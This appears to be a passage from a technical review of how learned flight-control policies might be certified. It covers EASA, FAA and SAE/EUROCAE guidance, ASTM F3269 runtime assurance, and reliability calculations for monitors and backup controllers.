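A network with 45 parameters, like Cao and colleagues' policy, has k = 1,440 when stored as 32-bit numbers. With 10,000 training examples, the margin is 22 percentage points. For a network with 111,000 parameters, like the one Tsai and colleagues trained to pick controllers, even a million examples give a margin above 100 percent, so the bound sets no limit. Tighter bounds exist, but for most networks a large independent test set is more practical evidence.

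Both formulas assume that the examples are independent and that the inputs seen in operation resemble them. But 15 images taken within one second over the same landing pad are not independent, and a camera that gets dirty after certification produces images that differ from the examples.

EASA sets objectives but leaves the choice of tools and processes to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore describes how to achieve those objectives as an open question.

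### ARP6983 and the machine learning constituent

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is turning learning assurance into an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. On a drone, this could be the network and the code that scales the gyroscope readings for it. A Simplex monitor written as ordinary code lies outside the constituent, so its developers would still follow DO-178C.

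Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the life cycle of a constituent in the draft:

1. Engineers derive the constituent's requirements from those of the whole system and decide on its architecture.
2. They collect and prepare data and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They build and train the model.
4. They check that the requirements are correct and complete, and that the data and the trained model meet them.
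5. They turn the model into software or a circuit under DO-178C or DO-254, and show that the onboard version performs like the trained one.

Engineers usually draw a conventional development process as a V, with design on the way down and testing on the way up. The committee calls the machine-learning process W-shaped because training the model forms one V and putting it on board forms another.

The draft also changes what it means for software to be correct. In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. But they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so a runway detector that misses some runways can be "correct" if its requirements allow that many misses. The engineers who design the rest of the aircraft then have to make those misses harmless.

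### What the draft leaves out

The August 2025 draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay fixed in service, and only where the hazard assessment calls for DAL C or lower. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for the higher levels, A and B.

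The committee is also behind schedule. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but that June EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's work list, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the committee next meets on 7 December. The standard has therefore not appeared, and its scope could still change.

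The same list includes a report on reinforcement learning, with a gap analysis of the standard, due on 30 June 2027. According to the presentation, a second issue of the standard will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. A finished standard for policies trained this way is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the draft because it has no labelled examples. A person can check the label on a runway image, but a policy's behaviour depends on the simulator and the reward formula, so these would need the scrutiny that the draft gives to data. A reward that barely penalises fast turns near the ground could produce a dangerous policy even if all the training records are in order.

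Imitation learning could offer a way around the exclusion. A network trained on recorded pairs of measurements and commands is a supervised model, even if the teacher that supplied the commands came from reinforcement learning. Its labels would be correct in that they match the teacher, but this wouldn't show that the teacher is safe, so an authority would have good reason to ask for evidence about the teacher as well.

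Both authorities take part in the committee but have reservations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't put enough emphasis on testing the finished model. This objection matters especially for control policies, since a well-documented training process can still produce a policy that crashes.

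### EASA's guidance and its first proposal

EASA sorts applications by how much they leave to the person in charge. EASA (2026) summarised its levels for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

| AI level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system collects and analyses information without contact with a user |
| 1 | The system assists a person, who makes the decisions |
| 2 | The system decides and acts automatically under human oversight |
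| 3 | The system operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 system can still be critical if a pilot relies on its advice during a landing.

Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and contains the objectives listed earlier. In its foreword, EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles an open question for one applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised models trained before flight, and none at DAL A or B.

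On 10 November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first step from guidance towards rules. The notice responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law in force since August 2024 that aviation rules have to take into account. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal consists of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow later.

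EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical a learned component may be. The proposal also rules out learning during operation, so developers may retrain a model only on the ground and must introduce the new version through a controlled change process. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains the policy while the backup controller flies, would not be allowed to do so in service.

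Most of the monitoring that the proposal requires differs from runtime assurance. Organisations must define performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records. These measures can reveal over weeks or months that a network is getting worse, for example because it makes errors when it encounters a new type of runway light, but they can't stop a bad motor command within 10 milliseconds.

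The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. A learned policy that directly commands the control surfaces fails both conditions.

The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the proposal. A second proposal is to connect the general framework to the binding regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for initial airworthiness and unmanned aircraft.

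### Proposed Issue 3 and oversight without a pilot

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from stored knowledge) and Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft is the only one of these aviation documents to cover reinforcement learning, but it is guidance, two steps away from a binding rule.

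mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, describes how the draft extends learning assurance. Developers have to show that the training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative. For a policy trained in a simulator, the scenarios would presumably take the place of the labelled data set. An engineer would have to justify the range of gusts, loads and sensor faults in the simulator, much as an image network's developer justifies the choice of images.

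Because nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, the draft uses the operational design domain (ODD) as a substitute for traceability. Developers can't trace an output to a requirement, but they can show that it arose under conditions for which they have evidence. That argument holds in flight only if someone or something detects when the aircraft leaves those conditions, as an ODD monitor is designed to do.

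The draft's most relevant new idea for runtime assurance is its two forms of oversight for Level 3, where no person watches continuously. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes over the person's monitoring role.

A Simplex monitor with a backup controller resembles such a system, because it is separate from the policy and can override it. But a human overseer also notices things that no stored inequality covers, such as smoke or a closed runway, so a monitor that checks only whether the state is recoverable would do only part of the overseer's job. *CoDANN II*, an earlier study by EASA and the company Daedalean, includes runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection in its analysis of a network that spots other aircraft.

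Two other proposals in the draft could help developers of learned policies. The first is a credit for net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so a policy whose errors could destroy the aircraft would not benefit. The second is shadow operation, in which a system collects evidence on real flights without controlling the aircraft. For a control policy, this evidence is incomplete because the recorded states result from another controller's commands and don't show where the policy's own commands would have taken the aircraft.

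Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 or for Level 3A, in which a person can still step in. He gave 2050 for Level 3B, in which nobody can step in.

### The FAA starts from individual projects

The FAA is working in the opposite order, agreeing on evidence with individual applicants first and leaving general rules for later. Each agreement takes the form of an issue paper, which settles how one project will comply. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with less critical functions. It also distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed, from "learning" models, which keep changing. Initial approvals are only for fixed models.

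Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe that company's small network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the origin of the training data, the training settings and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence. The approval is a precedent for the evidence an applicant can submit, but hardly for a network that controls an aircraft, because this function is DAL D and the pilot can ignore every recommendation.

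For future projects, the FAA has named six properties that developers should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the finished model:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the ODD
- expected error
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes with a small change in the input
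- completeness of the data

Sensitivity is easy to apply to a control policy because an engineer can measure how far the elevator command moves when the pitch-rate reading changes by one degree per second. Precision is harder to apply because reinforcement learning provides no expected output to compare with. The engineer would instead have to set a requirement for the aircraft's motion, such as reaching a commanded bank angle within three seconds and staying within two degrees of it.

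### Cars and industrial equipment

The corresponding documents for cars and industry come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They are voluntary, and none is a full international standard yet.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO issues while a field is still developing. ISO/PAS 8800 treats monitoring as one of several design measures that can limit the harm from a model's errors, and also covers measures taken after the vehicle has gone on sale.

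ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety in industry more generally. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its suggestions include a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits and a mechanism that detects when to switch away from the AI component, which come close to describing runtime assurance.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this into requirements and guidance. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An ISO document already includes the idea of a supervised learned policy, but manufacturers of industrial robots can't yet certify a robot against it.

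### An attitude controller on a small aircraft

Suppose a company wants to certify a learned policy for a two-seat aeroplane with one piston engine. The policy moves the elevator and ailerons 50 times a second to hold the pitch and bank angles the pilot selects. The company trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then froze its weights.

A wrong command close to the ground could kill both people on board. On an airliner, such a function would need DAL A. The FAA's less strict guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E of 2011, requires only DAL C for single-engine piston aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes) and limits catastrophic failures to one in a million flight hours. ARP6983 would therefore exclude this policy because of its training method, but not because of its level. On a large commuter aircraft, it would exclude the policy for both reasons.

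| Document | Latest status | Does it cover the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft industry standard, due at the end of 2026 | No, supervised learning only |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published guidance | No, it leaves reinforcement learning to later work |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | No, supervised and unsupervised learning only |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, comments closed in August 2026 | In principle |
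| FAA issue paper | Agreement for a single project | Only if the company negotiates one |

If the aeroplane flew without a pilot, the policy would probably fall under Level 3, and Proposed Issue 3 is the only EASA document in the table that covers that level.

The company could still use the objectives of Issue 2 as a checklist. LM-06 would be the easiest, because engineers can run the trained network and its onboard version on the same measurements and compare the commands. For LM-03, they would have to list the simulator as part of the training environment. They could also qualify the simulator, but that wouldn't establish that its model of the aeroplane is accurate.

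For LM-04, the company could use a statistical test like that of Cao and colleagues, but with a far stricter limit than 1 percent. To show with 99 percent confidence that failures occur no more than once per million flight hours, it would need about 4.6 million hours without a failure. A thousand simulators running in real time could complete those hours in 192 days, which a determined company could manage, but the result would apply only to the simulated aeroplane.

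DM-07 and DM-08 would be the hardest to meet because the company has no labels to check, and the published guidance does not define what makes a simulator or a reward formula good enough. *Certification of reinforcement learning applications for air transport* concludes more broadly that the existing rules offer no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning.

In practice, the company would have to approach an authority directly. The FAA could negotiate an issue paper, and EASA could set a special condition (a set of requirements for one product). Either would be going well beyond Collins's altitude adviser, and EASA would also have to depart from its current policy of accepting only supervised learning.

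## Does a certified monitor make an uncertified policy acceptable?

The company with the learned attitude controller could also leave the policy uncertified, develop a monitor and a conventional backup controller under the existing rules, and argue that these two keep the aeroplane safe whatever the policy commands. The standards body ASTM International has a standard for this approach, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. The first edition, from 2017, covered only drones. The current one is still written mainly for them but may also apply to crewed aircraft.

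### The argument behind ASTM F3269

F3269 calls the untrusted part the "complex function". This can be a neural network, a purchased autopilot without source code, or even a human pilot. Four trusted components surround it. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function (the backup controller) supplies a safe command, and a switch passes on one command or the other. The argument has four steps:

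1. Engineers determine which design assurance level (DAL) the function needs.
2. They develop the four trusted components to that level.
3. They show that, wherever the machine will operate, the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the backup can keep the machine safe.
4. The policy's mistakes then cannot cause the hazard, so the policy itself does not have to meet that level.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, wrote *ASTM F3269*. It gives the example of a function that needs Level A, whose monitor and backup then need Level A too. The company still has to do the most demanding kind of work, but on short conventional programs, which DO-178C suits.

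The standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"):

| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | Set an acceptable false-alarm rate |
| Prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands | Prevent frequent switching |
| Detect and handle failures of the trusted components | Separate the components from each other |
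| Operate only where monitor and backup both work | Do not use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed policy |

The last requirement depends on a calculation of coverage. If Mⱼ is the set of conditions in which monitor j reliably detects misbehaviour, and Rᵢ the set in which backup i keeps the machine safe, the system covers

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Suppose a drone's policy is meant to fly in winds of up to 12 metres per second, the monitor works up to 15, and the backup can hold the drone steady up to 10. The monitor and backup together then protect the drone only in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The company must either develop a backup that works up to 12 or forbid flights in winds above 10.

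Taken literally, the formula is too permissive. It would count a condition as covered even if the only monitor watches for terrain and the only backup handles geofence violations. Nagarajan and colleagues' description of the rule is stricter because it requires the monitor to be able to trigger a suitable backup.

### Who accepts the standard

Like DO-178C, F3269 counts only if an authority accepts it. FAA engineers helped write it. In 2020, Cofer described the goal as getting the FAA to agree that a drone maker may change the learned function without having the whole vehicle recertified. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes case-by-case agreements for learned functions, so a company can propose F3269 but can't count on its acceptance. EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* includes a table of the standards EASA recognises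 for checking drone designs, and F3269 is not in it.

Industry standards may soon matter more for American drones. The proposed Part 108, a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, would have manufacturers show compliance through FAA-approved standards instead of traditional certification, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA sent the final rule for government review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

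The FAA can also change a standard when accepting it. For example, the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* replaces every "should" with "must" in an ASTM standard on electrical loads. The same change to F3269 would make its advice on false alarms and badly designed policies binding.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The argument works only if engineers can write every hazard as a condition on quantities that the machine can measure. They can use systems theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find these conditions. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then ask whether each command would be dangerous if it were given in the wrong situation, omitted, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. For example, an evasive turn can be dangerous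 if it starts too late or continues until the aircraft crosses a geofence.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* applies this method to a planned flight test in which a learned policy flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A barrier filter handles two hazards, collision with the lead aircraft and crossing the geofence, both of which are easy to express as distances. The analysis also names criteria for smooth flight and for staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, which are not among the filter's tasks. Even with two well-defined hazards, the designers did not rely on the filter alone. A second monitor confines the aircraft to part of its normal flight envelope and can switch off both the policy and the filter, and a safety pilot is on board as the final safeguard.

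Some tests would use a simulated lead aircraft, whose position reaches the real aircraft as data. The filter's distance condition would be correct but would apply to the simulated aircraft, so the filter could keep the right distance from it while another real aircraft approached.

A driving simulation shows what can happen when a rule is missing. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, introduced faults into a car's high-level commands, so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted its fuel budget. They ran each monitor 108 times:

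| Monitor | Mission completed | Fault detected | Restricted zone entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Vehicle and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor's result is hardly surprising, because it had no information about checkpoints or zones. Whether these were failures of safety or only of the mission depends on what the designers consider a hazard, since a restricted zone might be a school playground or an airport. Once someone had written the rules down, the monitor could enforce them, but only partly, since the car still entered a restricted zone in 15 percent of the runs.

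Some safety conditions are easy to write but hard to measure. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety rules concern objects and their positions, not pixels. A monitor that keeps a drone away from people must first detect them, and the vision network that does this may be as hard to certify as the policy. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for the attitude controller, because conventional instruments measure pitch, bank and speed, but nobody has yet shown that they can for a drone that chooses its own landing place.

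### Seeing danger soon enough

The monitor also has to recognise danger early enough for the backup to prevent it. In the driving simulation, the monitor that checked only the current state detected 41 percent of the faults, yet the car completed no more missions than without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor often intervened only after the mission was badly compromised.

Other vehicles make this problem harder because their future movements are unknown. Suppose a monitor assumes that another aircraft, flying at 100 metres per second, will continue straight. If that aircraft instead turns at 3 degrees per second, it will be about a kilometre from its predicted position after 20 seconds. The monitor can repeat its prediction every second, but that helps only if enough time remains to respond after it detects the turn.

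F3269 requires designers to add up all the delays and set the switching threshold early enough to account for them. Designers can also have the monitor allow for every turn the other aircraft could make. The prediction then covers a much larger area, and the monitor will raise alarms about aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance.

The same conflict appears in NASA's tests of a monitor for an eight-rotor drone. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues set the monitor to treat the autopilot as failed only after its regular signal had been missing for more than 10 seconds. The long wait keeps brief interruptions from falsely triggering the monitor, but a drone moving at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time.

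### A backup that works everywhere

A gust or a broken motor can invalidate a backup controller's safety proof. F3269 provides no guarantee outside the conditions covered by the calculations, so a drone whose backup was calculated to handle winds of up to 10 metres per second has no guarantee if the wind reaches 11.

The monitor could order the drone to land before the wind exceeds what the backup can handle, for example at 8 metres per second. This requires a wind measurement, a landing place within reach, and a margin large enough for the wind to rise further during the descent. It turns a question about the backup into another measurable condition, which helps, but someone still has to think of every such condition.

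The hazard determines what counts as recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a geofence, so that it can't reach a populated area. The backup may sacrifice the drone because its purpose is to protect people on the ground, but an air taxi's backup can't do the same because the aircraft carries passengers.

They also describe a learning autopilot for small aeroplanes with two layers of backup. A conventional recovery function takes over from the network, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot and fly by hand. A pilot can handle situations the designers did not foresee, but needs time to understand them. Experiments on the aircraft considered for the formation test therefore stay well inside the normal flight envelope, so that the safety pilot has room to recover.

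### How reliable the monitor has to be

Suppose the policy issues an unsafe command once in 100 flight hours on average, and that such a command would destroy the aircraft if the monitor did not stop it. Let p be the probability that the monitor or the backup fails when needed. If the policy's mistakes and the failures of the monitor are independent, the aircraft is lost at a rate of

(1/100 per hour) × p

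To keep this rate below aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, p must be at most 10⁻⁷. The monitor may therefore fail at most once in every ten million times it has to intervene.

Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, takes ln(20)/10⁻⁷ demands without a failure, or about 30 million. (The 99 percent used in earlier sections would require 46 million.) If the testers waited for the policy to make 30 million mistakes by itself, they would need 3 billion flight hours, the same as for testing the complete aircraft directly. They can save time by deliberately feeding the monitor unsafe commands. With one command every 10 seconds, a thousand simulators would finish in three and a half days. But this covers only the faults and situations that the simulator includes, so the main evidence for a Level A monitor has to come from proofs and careful development.

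The demands on the monitor fall quickly if the policy is better or the limit less strict:

| Unsafe commands by the policy | Permitted losses per hour | Monitor may fail once in | Demands to test without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The last row uses the limit for the two-seat aeroplane in the previous section. Running its 30,000 demands at one every 10 seconds takes 83 hours on a single test bench, which can include the real flight computer and sensors.

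Like the statistical tests described earlier, these counts assume independent trials under realistic conditions. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. At 99 percent confidence, the first result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 37 percent, and the second with one as high as 2.3 percent.

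### One cause for two failures

The multiplication above is valid only if the policy and the monitor fail independently. Suppose that a share s of the policy's unsafe commands has a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a faulty gyroscope that both of them use. The rate then becomes roughly

(1/100 per hour) × (p + s)

| Share of unsafe commands with a shared cause | Losses per hour | Compared with the limit |
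|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | at the limit |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | twice |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | about 100 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | about 10,000 times |

If one in a thousand unsafe commands has a cause that also makes the monitor fail, the aircraft would be 10,000 times too dangerous even with a perfect monitor program. The test above would not reveal this problem, because it feeds unsafe commands to a healthy monitor without recreating whatever made the policy fail.

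Hardware isolation removes some shared causes of failure, and using different sensors removes others. Cofer's team used three monitors for the aircraft that a neural network steered along a runway from camera images. Each monitor estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line, one from satellite navigation, one from conventional image processing and one from inertial sensors. A selector always used the monitor with the highest confidence. The monitors were not fully independent, because the image-processing monitor could reset the satellite monitor's position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two. An error in the camera images could therefore affect the network and all three monitors.

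In NASA's tests, the monitor ran on its own computers, but its responses were flight modes of the commercial autopilot it was supposed to guard against. If it detected that the autopilot had failed, it could only command the same autopilot to land. This made sense for research flights, in which a pilot could take over, but F3269 would require the backup to be a trusted component.

F3269 also requires the input manager to check whether measurements are consistent with each other, as the RTLola monitor on the unmanned helicopter did with satellite position and acceleration. These checks catch many sensor faults, but not a mistaken assumption that the designers built into both the policy's simulator and the monitor's model. In the example above, s would have to be below one in 100 million to account for no more than a tenth of the permitted rate. No practical test can demonstrate a value that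 low, so engineers have to argue for it from the design.

### When interventions become a hazard

A monitor can cause an accident by intervening when nothing is wrong. If it wrongly orders an air taxi to make an emergency landing once in 100 hours, no more than one such landing in ten million can be allowed to end in a catastrophe. The backup must therefore be almost as safe as normal flight, or false alarms must be extremely rare. The network monitors described earlier, with false-alarm rates of around 1 percent per decision, raise false alarms far too often to be used to trigger such a landing.

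NASA's drone is an example of this danger. Its monitor ordered an immediate landing if satellite navigation failed or the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left. This response took priority over all others. The monitor took account of the people below only when the drone was at risk of losing control, so a false battery alarm over a crowd would have landed the drone among people. The tests used virtual crowds and buildings, so nobody was in danger.

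The researchers first made 61 flights in which the monitor only recorded what it would have done, then 54 in which it could command the autopilot. Such recordings are a good way to find false trips, because the primary controller stays in command and engineers can see whether the flight was safe without an intervention.

A milder first response also reduces unnecessary stops on the runway, where other aircraft may be landing. Cofer's runway system could order the aircraft to slow down before ordering it to stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

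Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system described earlier, is the best-known example of a system designed to avoid false trips. Its designers put "do no harm" first, "do not impede the pilot" second, and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots sometimes have to fly close to mountains, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them away. Auto GCAS therefore leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, and returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, an aircraft loses 100 metres of height every second, so if the system intervened one second earlier, the dive would have to end 100 metres higher.

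The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS in 2014, and by mid-2019 Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. This is strong evidence that a monitor can prevent deaths in service without making an aircraft unusable, but only weak evidence of how often the monitor fails, because the count excludes failures. Even if those seven incidents were the only times the system was needed, they would rule out only failure rates above 48 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

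Auto GCAS also has an unusually good primary controller, the pilot, who tries hard to avoid the ground, so the system rarely has to act. A learned policy may be much worse at avoiding danger, especially if it was trained behind a monitor that masked the effects of its mistakes, as some of the pendulum policies described earlier were.

### A learned collision-avoidance network in flight

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins Aerospace and Boeing tested the whole arrangement with two real aircraft. One aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. When the other received an alert, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way around the intruder. The runtime assurance software predicted the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each plan, assessed whether the aircraft would stay well clear, and selected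 one plan for the autopilot.

This monitor checked the results of both planners, much like Black-Box Simplex. However, a plan covers only a limited time, and the intruder's predicted path depends on assumptions about how that aircraft will behave.

The tests included encounters from different directions, a moving storm cell, and a case in which the aircraft had to replan to look further ahead. In another test, the team used a defective network so that the monitor would have errors to detect. Cofer doesn't report how many encounters the aircraft flew or how often the monitor intervened, so the flights show that the arrangement can work on a real aircraft, but not how reliable it is.

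Collins and Boeing engineers examined a collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a program that proves or refutes properties of neural networks. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that the aircraft, contrary to what anyone had intended, did not turn away from an approaching intruder that had already reached the minimum distance.

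A monitor could reject such a plan even if no one had found the fault beforehand. But this fault appears when the two aircraft are already close together, so the backup would have very little room left. If engineers find the fault on the ground, they can correct the network so that the monitor doesn't have to handle one of its hardest cases. Formal analysis and monitoring are therefore more useful together than either would be alone, and Cofer lists both as tools for certification.

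### How much confidence the policy still needs

The calculation above supports the warning by Hobbs and colleagues that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself. If a policy makes a hundredth as many mistakes, its monitor can miss a hundred times the share of them and still let the same number through. Such a policy also triggers shared failures and risky recoveries less often.

Evidence about the policy can be fairly easy to gather. About 30,000 simulated hours without an unsafe command would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the policy issues no more than one unsafe command per 10,000 hours on average. Together with 300,000 demands that the monitor handles correctly, this would replace the 3 billion flight hours of a direct test, to the extent that the simulations are realistic and the policy and monitor fail independently.

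But if the safety case relies on how rarely the policy errs, the company has to measure that rate again after every retraining. This removes one of the main benefits of runtime assurance, the freedom to retrain the policy with little extra work. The company can avoid remeasuring only by assuming that the policy misbehaves constantly, and then the monitor and backup have to be good enough to handle that.

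In newer work, some of the same researchers call for evidence on both the policy and the monitor. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) test a learned attitude controller in simulation, then on the flight processor, with real sensors and actuators, and finally in orbit. At each stage the controller's commands affect what it measures next, so the tests reveal its behaviour over time. In flight, a watchdog monitors the network's internals for signs of declining performance, while separate runtime assurance enforces the hard limits.

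For the two-seat aeroplane, a certified monitor looks like a reasonable basis for an application. The relevant quantities can be measured, a conventional attitude controller can serve as the backup, and the required reliability can be demonstrated on a test bench. The company would still have to persuade the authority that the policy and the monitor share no serious cause of failure, and explain why the policy is worth using when the backup can already fly the aeroplane.

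On an airliner, the same argument would need a monitor a thousand times as reliable, and evidence of independence that is much harder to provide. For some systems on small drones, the FAA's roadmap suggests that Level D may be enough, even if their failure could lead to a loss of control. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a fixed network can meet the Level D software objectives by itself. A monitor may therefore not be necessary for approval on such a drone, though it could still prevent many crashes.
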